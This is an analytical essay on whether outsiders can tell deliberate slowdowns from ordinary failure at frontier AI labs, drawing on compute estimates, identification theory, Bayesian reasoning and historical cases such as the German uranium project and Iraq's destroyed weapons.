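# Can outsiders tell deliberate restraint from ordinary failure at AI labs?

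## The question, and when evidence can separate two causes

Frontier AI labs, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Sometimes one falls behind its close competitors, and its model comes out late, is weaker than people expected, or never comes out. The lab's leaders may have chosen to go slower, or they may have tried to keep up and failed. Outsiders see only part of what a lab does, mainly whom it hires, how much computing power it buys and when it releases its models, and it is not obvious that they could ever tell the two cases apart. Whether they can matters to a rival deciding how hard to race, and to any government that wants to check whether a lab has kept a promise to slow down.

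### How much of a lab's work shows

Capability work is the research, engineering and training meant to make AI models able to do more. Its best-known part is the final training run, the long computation that produces a released model. This run begins with pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Most of the money goes to work done before the final run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, list experiments at various scales, synthetic data (training material that other models write), trials of ideas that may fail, and whole models that labs never release. They estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. For Z.ai and MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their research spending when they listed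 shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, the estimates are 12.3% and 22.6%.

The sample is only three companies, and Denain and Wu had to assume chip prices and chip efficiency to convert training runs into dollars. Even so, the estimates would have to be badly wrong for final runs to make up most of the spending. A lab could halve its experiments, and its next release might look much the same.

Outside analysts follow computing power more closely than any other evidence of what labs are doing. The research group Epoch AI estimates how much each lab uses from disclosures about electrical power, financial filings, other analysts' figures and its own study of large data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, with a 90% range from 842,000 to 1,717,000. The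 range for Google DeepMind is wider, from about 1 million to 2.5 million, because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other AI products. Only OpenAI has directly disclosed its capacity over time. It gave the figures as electrical power, roughly 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

Labs that rent their computers also show up in other companies' filings. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an analysis from July 2026, points to a filing by the data-centre company TeraWulf that discloses a twenty-year lease of roughly 401 megawatts in Kentucky, with the capacity due in 2027 and 2028. Some deals are missing from these filings. A deal reportedly worth $6.8 billion with CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, appears in a CoreWeave press release but in none of its securities filings.

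Contracts of this kind also show only what leaders wanted when they signed. If the same leaders decided this month to slow down, the buildings already under contract would keep arriving for years. Different kinds of evidence can also conflict. As Epoch AI noted, OpenAI had used about a hundred times as much computing to train each numbered generation of GPT as the one before, until GPT-5 broke the pattern. Data centre construction continued throughout, so observers would have reported a slowdown or the opposite depending on whether they watched only training runs or only construction sites.

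### Restraint, failure and outside constraint

Deliberate restraint is a decision by an organisation's leaders to do less of something than they could, whatever the motive. Ordinary failure is falling short of what the organisation was trying to do, through poor management, technical error or bad luck. An outside constraint is a limit the organisation did not choose, such as a shortage of chips or a legal ban.

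The first definition deliberately leaves out motive. A lab shows restraint in capability work if it cuts back research because its leaders fear what the next model could do, and also if it moves chips from research to paying customers for the revenue. Outsiders who cannot tell whether leaders made a decision at all have little hope of telling why, so it is best to keep the two questions separate.

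"Less" research can also mean either a smaller share of a lab's computing or a smaller amount, and the share can fall while the amount rises. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing roughly equally between research and serving users in 2025, while research had a larger share in 2024. But the whole fleet grew from about 386,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million over the year, so research computing more than doubled even if every chip had gone to research in 2024. The falling share therefore didn't mean that OpenAI did less research, though its leaders could have given research more computing.

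An outside constraint can look like restraint. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay written that month about Anthropic's plan to go public, says this is hard to tell from a voluntary pause from outside, since the models are unavailable either way. That overstates the difficulty in this case, because reporters knew about the order. The comparison fits better when a lab is short of chips and doesn't disclose it.

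The three causes can also occur together. Leaders who cannot get enough chips still choose how to divide the ones they have. After a training run goes wrong, leaders may decide that a smaller model was the safer plan anyway, and partly believe it. One cause can also lead to another. If a lab holds back for a year and its most ambitious researchers leave, it may later try to catch up and fail.

### Why a lab's own account may mislead

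Labs have reasons to present failure as restraint and restraint as failure, so outsiders can't rely on the simplest method, which is to ask a lab why it fell behind.

Restraint is hard to admit to because people in the industry expect any lab that slows down alone to lose. In July 2026 employees of the leading labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 of them. They warned that AI capabilities might soon outrun people's ability to control them, and that the world might need a way to gain time. But they said each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and they asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. The signers included people with the power to set a lab's speed, such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Axios'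 *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, published that month, compared the labs' position to a game theory problem in which two players would do better if both held back than if both pressed on. Each does better by pressing on whatever the other does, so both press on.

The statement is imperfect evidence because it gives leaders an excuse for not slowing down alone, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped to shape the wording. But what labs did earlier that year supports the claim. In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy a commitment to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it no longer made sense to make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* adds that by June traders on a prediction market had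 cut their estimate of the chance that the policy would ever lead to a pause from about a third to about 2%. Pressure this strong should make it rare for a lab to hold back alone, although OpenAI and Anthropic did announce slowdowns of their own in 2026. The pressure also gives leaders who do hold back a reason to keep quiet about it.

Investors are part of that pressure. The same essay cites a calculation by the research firm PitchBook that Anthropic's May 2026 valuation makes sense only if its yearly revenue reaches $345 billion to $450 billion by 2030. An admitted pause would make that growth harder to believe. In October the company filed its prospectus, which describes the business to future shareholders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that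 Anthropic does not intend to slow its work alone, and expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to improve itself. Having told investors that, its leaders would find it easier to slow down quietly than to announce it. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, notes that the prospectus shows who may pause a release, and urges investors to test whether those people would keep that authority after a missed revenue target.

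A lab may lose staff whether it holds back or presses ahead. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists the loss of key staff as a risk to the business, and a researcher who joined a lab to work at the frontier may leave if it steps back. But Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 because he did not want to contribute to a race he thought reckless, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Leaders may therefore be tempted to describe the same decision differently to different employees.

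Customers who build products on a lab's models want to hear that better ones are coming. Denain and Wu point out that a lagging company can avoid expensive experiments just by learning that something is possible. A lab that announces it is holding back a powerful model gives its rivals that knowledge and signals that now is a good time to catch up. The US government has not made openness easier either. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, "We can't pause", arguing that China would not.

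A lab risks almost nothing by presenting a failure as restraint. If a training run produces a disappointing model, a chief executive will sound better saying "we decided to take more time over safety" than "it didn't work", and the claim may even help sales. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models without restrictions and lost a $200 million contract over it. Between February and late May its valuation rose from $380 billion to $965 billion. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* interprets this as evidence that the market rewards visible safety. Fast-growing revenue explains the rise at least as well, but a chief executive who believes that caution sells will be tempted to claim it even if that belief is wrong. Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the industry, complained that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the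 opposite.

So an observer who takes labs at their word will miss restraint that leaders concealed and credit labs with restraint that never happened. Evidence that leaders don't write themselves would be better, if it can separate deliberate restraint from ordinary failure.

### What unlimited data could and could not settle

Economists call this problem identification, the question of whether a given type of data, in any amount, could single out one explanation. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel 2018), a survey of the many ways economists use the term, defines φ as everything that an unlimited amount of the available type of data would reveal, and θ as what the researcher wants to know. If only one value of θ is compatible with φ, given the researcher's assumptions, then φ identifies θ. If two values of θ could both produce the same φ, they are observationally equivalent, and no amount of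 that type of data can tell them apart.

A small model shows how this can happen to someone watching an AI lab. Suppose that

progress = productivity × share of resources spent on capability work × total resources.

Productivity here means the progress a lab makes per unit of resources it uses for capability work, and an able lab has a productivity of 1.0. Suppose labs usually use 80% of their resources for this work. An able lab with resources of 100 then makes progress of 1.0 × 0.8 × 100 = 80. Now suppose outsiders see a lab that makes progress of only 60.

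| Lab | Productivity | Share | Resources | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able, holding back | 1.0 | 0.6 | 100 | 60 |
| Badly run | 0.75 | 0.8 | 100 | 60 |
| Able, short of chips | 1.0 | 0.8 | 75 | 60 |
| Somewhat badly run, holding back a little | 0.86 | 0.7 | 100 | about 60 |

If outsiders can see only progress, all four labs are observationally equivalent. If they also learn that total resources are 100, they can rule out the lab that is short of chips and infer that productivity times share equals 0.6. Neither number can exceed 1 in this model, so each must lie between 0.6 and 1. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, calls this kind of result partial identification, meaning that the data and assumptions together narrow the range of possible answers without reducing it to one. Here, the able lab and the badly run one both remain possible.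 Real outsiders may not get even that far, because a range for Anthropic whose top is twice its bottom is too wide to distinguish resources of 100 from resources of 75.

In the mixed case in the last row of the table, it is unclear how much of the shortfall to blame on restraint. The lab is 20 points below the 80 it could have reached. If its leaders went back to the usual share of 0.8 and changed nothing else, progress would rise by about 9. If they repaired the management and kept the share at 0.7, it would rise by 10. They would recover the remaining point or so only by doing both, because the terms multiply.

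This problem would remain even with much more data of the same kind. Suppose outsiders measure the lab's progress with a random error of about 10 points. From one measurement, they cannot tell 60 from 70. Averaging a hundred independent measurements reduces the error to about 1 point, so they know the figure is close to 60, but they know no more than before about whether the lab held back. In 1949, the economist Tjalling Koopmans distinguished between limits that come from a small sample and limits that would remain with an infinite one. The second kind are identification problems. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, explains that more data of the same kind cannot solve them, and that they require either stronger assumptions or a different kind of data.

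Analysts who make stronger assumptions can reach opposite conclusions from the same data. One who assumes that the lab is as well run as ever will set productivity at 1.0, calculate a share of 0.6 and report restraint. Another who assumes that every lab races as hard as it can will set the share at 0.8, calculate a productivity of 0.75 and report failure. Both have done the arithmetic correctly. Manski calls such pairs "dueling certitudes", and his "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that inferences become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. He also knows of no serious reason to think that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, although many people would favor failure because it is a simpler explanation than a secret decision. He adds that a decision maker often need not choose between the hypotheses. A government can look for the policy whose worst result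 under either explanation is the least bad.

The other solution is to collect different data that measures the share directly. Productivity is the term that causes the problem in the model, and Lewbel lists unobserved production efficiency among the common reasons why identification fails. If an inspector read the lab's computing logs and found that the share was between 0.55 and 0.65, that would rule out the badly run lab, whose share is 0.8. An embedded evaluator, meaning an outside assessor with access inside a lab close to that of an employee, might be able to do this, but nobody can do it from job advertisements.

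Outsiders can sometimes wait for a separating change, an event after which restraint and failure predict different behaviour. An early example comes from the market for pig iron, where supply and demand together determine prices and quantities, so data on prices and quantities does not by itself reveal either curve. In 1915 Philip Wright noticed that an apparent demand curve sloping the wrong way was really the supply curve, which the data traced because demand had shifted and supply had not. Outsiders watching a lab similarly need an event that changes the reward for going faster but not the lab's competence. The dispute over California's power plants in 2000 and 2001 shows how much such an event can settle.

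### Weighing clues that settle nothing alone

Outsiders usually have only small pieces of evidence that fit one explanation somewhat better than the other, with no inspector or convenient event to settle the question. The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable a piece of evidence is under restraint as under ordinary failure. Multiplying the odds of restraint before seeing the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after seeing it.

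These numbers are invented. Suppose that when a lab falls behind, the odds are 1 to 9 that its leaders held back on purpose, or a probability of 10%. Then a release date slips. This happens in 60% of cases of restraint and 30% of cases of failure, so the odds double to 2 to 9, or 18%. Over the next few months, the lab doesn't hire a new head of training or poach engineers to fix what went wrong. Labs that hold back have nothing to fix, so suppose that 60% of them do no such hiring, compared with 20% of failing labs. This triples the odds to 6 to 9, or 40%. The two modest clues have quadrupled the probability of restraint, but failure is still more likely.

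Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if the clues are independent given the explanation. Among failing labs, those that slip must be just as likely as the others to skip repair hiring, and the same must hold among labs that hold back. This could easily be false, because a failing lab that is running out of money may both miss its date and be unable to hire. If 40% of the failing labs that slip do no repair hiring, instead of 20%, the second ratio falls from 3 to 1.5, and the final probability falls from 40% to 25%.

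The calculation also assumed that a lab that was not holding back must have been failing, but it could instead have been constrained from outside. Suppose the starting probabilities are 10% for restraint, 80% for failure and 10% for a shortage of chips, and that a lab short of chips slips and skips repair hiring exactly as often as one that holds back. If the clues are again independent, the probabilities become 30% for restraint, 30% for shortage and 40% for failure. Restraint and shortage are observationally equivalent as far as these two types of clue go, so they will stay equally likely however many such clues arrive. The evidence can only take probability away from failure.

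The starting odds of 1 to 9 could come from past delays. Suppose outsiders know of twenty delays at AI labs and later learned the causes of ten, one of which was restraint. That gives odds of 1 to 9 if restraint was as common among the unexplained delays as among the explained ones. Statisticians call this the assumption that data are missing at random, and Manski considers it rarely credible outside a well-run experiment. It is especially doubtful here because when leaders succeed in hiding restraint, their cases remain unexplained. Without the assumption, restraint could account for anywhere from one to eleven of the twenty delays. Applying the same two clues, with their combined ratio of 6, then gives a final probability anywhere from 24% to 88%.

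### Mimicry and costly signals

The example so far assumes that the lab acts as though nobody were watching, but its leaders know that people are. They can use mimicry, which means acting as a different kind of organisation would so that outsiders cannot tell the two apart. A lab that is holding back can look like one that is struggling if it hires a few well-known engineers, talks about fixing problems, and puts out minor updates to keep to its release dates. If every such lab does this well enough, the chance of no repair hiring under restraint drops from 60% to 20%, and the chance of a missed release date drops from 60% to 30%. These are the same as the chances under failure, so both ratios are now 1 and the probability of restraint stays at 10% whatever outsiders see. Failing labs can bring about the same result by not hiring and by mentioning safety when they miss release dates.

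The clues still provide some evidence when mimicry is partial. If half of the labs that hold back disguise their restraint, the two clues together have a ratio of 3.5 and the probability of restraint is 28%, compared with 10% if all of them disguise it and 40% if none do. To calculate this, outsiders would need to know how common the disguise is, but they will not have counted the labs that disguise themselves well.

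A costly signal is hard to mimic because it is worth sending for one type of organisation but not for another. The difference in cost between them matters more than the cost itself. Suppose that being believed when it claims restraint is worth 10 to a lab, and that some way of proving the claim costs 6 to a lab that is holding back and 14 to one that is failing. Only the lab that is holding back will send the signal, so outsiders can believe it. If the signal costs both labs 6, both will send it and outsiders will learn nothing. Anthropic's refusal of the military's terms was expensive, and it is fair evidence that the company will give up money for a principle. It would be poor evidence about why a model was late, since a failing lab could have turned down the same contract. Showing an outside assessor a strong model that the public cannot use is much better evidence, because a lab that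 tried to build such a model and failed has nothing to show. However, a lab whose leaders held back earlier and never trained the model has nothing to show either.

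## The German uranium project: a failure later described as restraint

When the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima in August 1945, German physicists had not built one despite almost six years of wartime work on nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. Some of them said they had never wanted to succeed, and historians have argued about that claim ever since. The historians have had far better evidence than outsiders usually get about an AI lab, including the project's secret reports and transcripts of the scientists' private conversations.

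### A project that stayed small

Otto Hahn and Fritz Straßmann discovered fission in Berlin in December 1938. When war began in September 1939, the German army's weapons office took over research on it and asked Werner Heisenberg, a founder of quantum mechanics, to set out the theory. He reported that December that a reactor, which releases energy gradually, could run on ordinary uranium with the help of heavy water, a rare form of water that slows neutrons. An explosive would need almost pure uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is extremely hard to separate.

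The project never grew large. Popp and de Klerk (2023), in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, count fewer than a hundred people, scattered over 22 institutes in 12 cities. It cost about 10 million marks over the whole war, roughly a thousandth of what the Americans spent on their own bomb programme, the Manhattan Project. Germany did find money for other weapons. Its V-2 rocket cost 2 billion marks, according to Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*

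A reactor offered a second route to a bomb. As it runs, it turns some of its common uranium into plutonium, which also explodes and which chemists can separate far more easily. Heisenberg's colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker told the army in 1940 that a reactor would produce a new explosive element. The army praised the idea in the introduction and conclusion of its February 1942 review of the project, but Popp and colleagues found that the technical chapters record no work on it.

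By then the army was giving up the project. In December 1941, with the war in Russia going badly, it had to concentrate on research that would produce weapons within about nine months, and handed the uranium work to a civilian research council. In June 1942 the armaments minister, Albert Speer, heard the scientists' case and concluded that no bomb would be ready during the war. Small reactor experiments went on until 1945, but none reached a self-sustaining chain reaction.

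The army and Speer could have paid for a bigger project but chose not to, because they expected the results to come too late to matter. The physicists later made a different claim, that they themselves had held back on principle.

### What the Allies could see

The Allies assumed that Germany was racing for a bomb. Germans had discovered fission and, according to HistoryNet, had started uranium research two years before the Americans. They had also quickly rebuilt a heavy water plant in Norway after a raid damaged it. These facts were good evidence of ability and interest, but not of the size of the effort. Preston (2017), in a student thesis on the intelligence work, describes analysts piecing together fragments from many sources and wrongly concluding that the German government was trying to build a bomb.

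A few scientists came closer to the truth by reading German physics journals. Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist in Britain, had written a memorandum with Otto Frisch in 1940 explaining how a uranium bomb could work. He followed the German literature for the first years of the war and concluded that Germany had no crash programme. German journals published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many of them by people any bomb project would have needed.

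But the papers could have been a disguise. Klaus Fuchs, who worked with Peierls, examined a German article on separating isotopes, probably in late 1941, and thought it had little practical value, but he warned that it might be a "blind". In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that designed the American bomb, raised the same possibility about a paper by two of Heisenberg's co-workers. A secret bomb project could have planted one naive paper more easily than it could have spared its best physicists to write hundreds of papers on other subjects, so the whole body of work was much stronger evidence than any single article. Popp and colleagues write that the Americans probably never studied that body of work systematically, and that no prudent intelligence officer would have treated it as proof.

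The Alsos mission, an American intelligence unit, followed the Allied armies through Europe looking for German nuclear research. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read papers that German physicists had left in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. The mission went on to collect about 400 secret reports and found no trace of even the early stages of bomb development. The captured documents settled whether Germany had a bomb, and people then argued about why it did not.

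### Three explanations for the missing bomb

The journalist Robert Jungk presented the most flattering explanation in *Brighter Than a Thousand Suns* (1956), that the physicists had kept the bomb from Hitler. Thomas Powers revived this explanation in *Heisenberg's War* (1993), asking why Germany had not even made a big effort to build a bomb. Landsman (2002) reports in *Getting even with Heisenberg*, a review of the dispute, that scholars received Powers' book badly and that Jungk himself later gave up his heroic portrait of Heisenberg.

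Goudsmit thought the Germans had not understood the bomb. In his 1947 book about the Alsos mission, he also blamed political interference, complacency and the scientists' deference to Heisenberg. The historian Paul Lawrence Rose argued in 1998 that the project failed mainly because Heisenberg had wrongly calculated in 1940 that a bomb would need tons of uranium-235, and therefore never recommended an all-out effort.

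According to Mark Walker, the leading historian of the project, officials decided against an industrial-scale effort because they reasonably judged that a bomb could not be ready before the war ended. The physicists meanwhile did competent work with what they had. In his 2024 book, Walker says that whether the physicists tried to build a bomb depends on what "try" means. They did not make the enormous industrial effort a bomb required, but he thinks they worked as hard as their resources allowed.

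Popp and de Klerk dispute that last point. They note that nobody in the project worked on bomb physics or plutonium, that the reactor experiments stayed below the size needed for a chain reaction, and that the scientists' reports never asked for more money or staff. They infer that the physicists, and even the army office, avoided progress so that politicians would not take an interest in a bomb. Three years later, writing with Reed, they concluded that the Germans "neither tried nor failed", because the project was only ever exploratory. This time they wrote that "we will never know" whether the physicists had been keeping their distance from a brutal regime.

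The second answer is safer. Physicists who feared giving Hitler a bomb would not have asked for more staff, but neither would physicists who thought a bomb was twenty years away, so we cannot tell the two groups apart from this evidence.

### The Farm Hall recordings

From July 1945 to January 1946 the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and listened to them through hidden microphones. The scientists, who included Heisenberg, Weizsäcker and Hahn, seem to have believed they were speaking privately. Walther Gerlach, who had run the project in its last years, once warned a colleague not to admit in front of "these two Englishmen" that they should have done more. The transcripts became public in 1992.

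If Jungk and Powers were right, the physicists should have quickly grasped how the Americans had built the bomb, and somebody should have mentioned in private the secret they had kept. If Goudsmit and Rose were right, the news should have baffled them, and their explanations of the bomb should have been wrong. Walker's account falls between these. It suggests that the physicists would have known the general principles and talked mostly about labour, money and time. They might never have done the detailed calculations, because nobody had needed them.

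When Heisenberg first heard about Hiroshima, on the evening of 6 August, he doubted that the weapon had anything to do with uranium. Hahn pointed out that Heisenberg used to say a bomb needed 50 kilograms of uranium-235 and was now saying two tons. Later that night, after a fuller BBC report had convinced everyone, Heisenberg explained his reasoning to Hahn alone. *Bomb Apologetics* (Bernstein and Cassidy, 1995) reconstructs it as follows.

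1. A large explosion requires splitting roughly 10²⁴ atoms, the number in about a kilogram of uranium-235.
2. Each split atom releases two neutrons, which split two more atoms, so the number doubles with every generation. Since 2⁸⁰ is about 10²⁴, this takes 80 generations.
3. A neutron travels about 6 centimetres before it splits an atom, and each new neutron sets off in a random direction. In a random walk the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, which gives 6 × √80, or about 54 centimetres.
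4. The bomb must therefore be a ball with a radius of 54 centimetres, which Heisenberg said would weigh about a ton.

A ball that size would really weigh about 13 tons, more than any bomber of the time could carry. The method was also wrong, because it assumed that the uranium had to contain a whole 80-generation chain. The uranium only has to be big enough that the neutrons from each fission cause, on average, more than one further fission before they escape. The smallest amount that allows this is the critical mass, which does not depend on the number of generations. Landsman gives the correct figure as 15 to 60 kilograms, depending on whether a heavy casing surrounds the uranium.

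Heisenberg told Hahn that "quite honestly I have never worked it out", because he had never believed anyone could obtain pure uranium-235. On 14 August, after a week's thought, he gave his colleagues a lecture that used essentially the right method. Landsman calls the resulting figure realistic, while Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, calls it better but still inaccurate. The biographical essay *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* quotes the view of Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work on the American bomb. Bethe thought the error and the quick correction together proved that Heisenberg had not worked on a bomb, and that he "could have derived the information if he had tried".

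Weizsäcker gave the other famous explanation on the night of the news, saying that they had not built a bomb because "all the physicists didn't want to do it, on principle". Hahn answered at once that he did not believe it, though he was thankful they had not succeeded. Erich Bagge, one of the younger physicists, later called the claim absurd and said it might be true of Weizsäcker but "not for all of us". Weizsäcker himself wasn't consistent. In GHDI's *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, an online edition of the British report, he says that everyone had thought the work could not be finished during the war, and that with an earlier start they might have had a bomb by the winter of 1944.

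The recordings are strong evidence against Powers's claim that Heisenberg secretly worked out the bomb during the war. If he had, he would have had to fake a wrong calculation for a friend, in private, after the Americans had already shown that a bomb was possible. Bernstein and Cassidy find that idea absurd, and it is hard to see what he would have gained. The transcripts never mention a secret, but this is weaker evidence because the British transcribed only the conversations they thought useful for intelligence.

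The recordings are less useful for deciding between Rose and Walker. The scientists talked a great deal about resources, as Walker would expect. Paul Harteck, who had worked on separating isotopes, said they could never have employed 56,000 workers. Heisenberg said that in 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000. He could have meant that they had scruples about the weapon or that they were afraid of promising too much. Bagge thought that if Germany had spent 10 billion marks and failed, every physicist would have had his head cut off.

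Walker attributes much of the confusion to thin news reports and the scientists' desperate wish to believe that nobody had outdone them. That explains their disbelief well but Heisenberg's calculation less well, because his mistake was about how chain reactions work, and he could have avoided it without news from America.

Rose, however, has to explain the lower wartime figures. Besides the 50 kilograms that Hahn remembered, the army's 1942 review gave 10 to 100 kilograms, and Heisenberg told an official that June that a bomb would be about the size of a pineapple. Rose replies that these figures referred to plutonium. Landsman still finds the conflict puzzling, because plutonium's critical mass is about a third of uranium-235's, not hundreds of times smaller. Whichever material the review's figures referred to, officials who read it learned that a bomb might need only kilograms of explosive,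 so an estimate in tons cannot be the whole reason they turned the project down.

### How the motives changed in memory

At Farm Hall, the scientists all signed a statement saying that Germany had lacked the technical means to make a bomb. This first joint account gave no moral reasons, but a moral version was already taking shape in private. Max von Laue, a physicist held with the others although he had not worked on the project, recalled in a 1959 letter that his colleagues had developed a shared story over meals, with Weizsäcker leading, and said he had heard no ethical point of view. Critics of the physicists often quote this letter. But it is hard to reconcile with the one Laue wrote to his son on 7 August 1945, the day after Hiroshima, which said that "basically none of us wanted to place such a weapon into Hitler's hands". Laue had less reason than most to distort either account.

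Heisenberg's recollections also changed, usually in ways that flattered him. On 6 August 1945 he said that about a year earlier a Foreign Office contact had asked whether the Americans could drop a uranium bomb on Dresden, and that he had answered no "with complete conviction". The next day he said he had told a senior SS officer in July 1944 that an American bomb was "absolutely possible". Wellerstein (2013) notes this change in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* By 1956 Heisenberg was describing the visitor as an envoy from Hermann Göring, and said he had answered that a bomb was very unlikely but not out of the question. These may have been separate conversations, but if so, he gave contradictory answers at about the same time.

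Heisenberg gave the 1956 version in *Two Letters from Werner Heisenberg to Robert Jungk*. He also recalled there that the group had worked out the bomb's dimensions "already the next day" after Hiroshima, but he gave his corrected lecture eight days after the bombing. He separately told the writer David Irving that the scientists had kept the plutonium route to themselves, but wartime documents show that he explained it to military audiences at least twice in 1942.

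Heisenberg warned Jungk that his memory might deceive him, and he denied having been part of the resistance to Hitler. His case for restraint was also subtler than Jungk's. He argued that because a bomb was possible but enormously difficult, physicists could truthfully tell officials either that it would come too late or that a supreme effort might just succeed. They could therefore influence the outcome by choosing which to stress. But he also said repeatedly that he was glad events had spared him the moral decision, and if they had, he never made the choice his defenders praise him for.

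Heisenberg's most disputed memory is of his visit to Niels Bohr, his former mentor, in occupied Copenhagen in September 1941. Heisenberg wrote to Jungk in 1957 that he had asked whether physicists on all sides might agree not to work on atomic bombs. When Bohr read this in the Danish edition of Jungk's book, he drafted a reply that he never sent. In it, he told Heisenberg "how much your memory has deceived you" and said Heisenberg had given him the firm impression that Germany, under Heisenberg's leadership, was doing everything it could to develop atomic weapons. Rollins College's *Bohr to Heisenberg 1956* reproduces the draft in English.

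Bohr's family released the letter in February 2002 with ten related documents. It counts against Heisenberg's version, because Bohr had no failure to excuse and seems to have written it in private anger. But the Niels Bohr Archive's *Release of documents relating to 1941 Bohr-Heisenberg meeting* cautions that all the papers were written at least sixteen years after the meeting and repeatedly get its date wrong. Michael Frayn, whose play *Copenhagen* had made the meeting famous, wrote in The New York Review of Books that the letter mostly reinforced the views commentators already held.

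Even if Bohr remembered every word correctly, the draft is evidence of what Heisenberg led him to believe, and he was wrong to believe that Germany was doing everything it could. Bohr had known Heisenberg, the project's leading scientist, for years and heard about the work directly from him, but he was still mistaken in a way that the project's budget and staff lists would have corrected.

### The competence test

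When an organisation says it declined to do something, outsiders can ask whether it knew how. This competence test is useful because it depends less on motives, which people can keep reinterpreting for decades, than on knowledge, which is harder to fake afterwards. In 1957 Heisenberg could say whatever he liked about his intentions in 1941, but he couldn't change the incorrect calculation he had given Hahn.

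The German physicists cannot have withheld a bomb design, because they did not have one. They knew that a bomb would need nearly pure uranium-235 or plutonium, but they had no working account of how it would explode, no measurements of the relevant quantities and no sample of either material.

Failing the test doesn't rule out every kind of restraint, because people can also decide not to find something out. Frisch and Peierls produced their memorandum in a few days, and Heisenberg needed about a week at Farm Hall. He and his colleagues could have done the same in 1940, so their ignorance was partly a result of what they chose to investigate. They may have avoided the problem because they feared the answer, or because they thought it had no practical use in wartime. Only records from the time could show which, and the surviving ones are ambiguous. For instance, Heisenberg helped to block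 a plan to bring Bohr's cyclotron to Germany, where physicists could have used it to make and study traces of plutonium. He may have wanted to slow bomb research, but he was also trying to stop the occupiers from plundering Bohr's institute.

An organisation can also pass the test without having held back. Even if Heisenberg had known everything in the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, Germany would still have lacked the factories to enrich uranium, and Popp and colleagues judge that it could not have built a uranium bomb. They think it had at best a small chance of building a few plutonium bombs, and only if it had begun a determined programme by about the middle of 1940. To conclude that an organisation held back, outsiders need to know that it had the means as well as the knowledge.

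If an AI lab says it chose not to build a stronger model, the best evidence that it knew how would be dated internal records, such as results from smaller versions, a costed training plan, or a record of the meeting where leaders rejected it. A lab that can produce only its leaders' recollections has no better evidence than Heisenberg had. Iraq's evidence was much stronger, because it had made and used the chemical weapons it later destroyed.

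## Iraq's destroyed weapons and Iran's halted programme: restraint that states concealed

Iraq used chemical weapons in its war with Iran in the 1980s, so nobody doubted that it could make them. In 1991 its leaders secretly destroyed the weapons they had hidden from United Nations inspectors, and in 2003 the United States and Britain invaded to remove weapons that no longer existed. Iran stopped designing a nuclear weapon in autumn 2003, but American intelligence agencies believed for almost four more years that it was still trying to get one. Both governments concealed their restraint, and enough evidence later emerged to show where outsiders had gone wrong.

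### What Iraq destroyed

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in early 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles, and kept trade sanctions in place until it did. Iraq declared some weapons and hid others, then destroyed much of what it had hidden, without telling the inspectors.

The Iraq Survey Group, which Charles Duelfer led, searched the country after the 2003 invasion. It judged that Iraq destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and made no more (Duelfer 2004, *Regime Strategic Intent*, and the findings published with it). Iraq ended its nuclear programme the same year, and appears to have destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. It kept the means of making new biological weapons for longer. Between 1992 and 1994 it greatly expanded Al Hakam, a factory it passed off as a civilian plant. It gave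 up the programme only in late 1995, when the economy was at its lowest point and discovery would have ruined its chances of ending sanctions.

The UN's order was an outside constraint, but Iraq was successfully evading it when it destroyed the hidden weapons, so destroying them was a choice. In the nuclear programme, Iraq became less and less able to reverse that choice as its scientists lost their skills. But Duelfer thought that in 2003 Iraq could probably still have made large quantities of mustard gas within three to six months.

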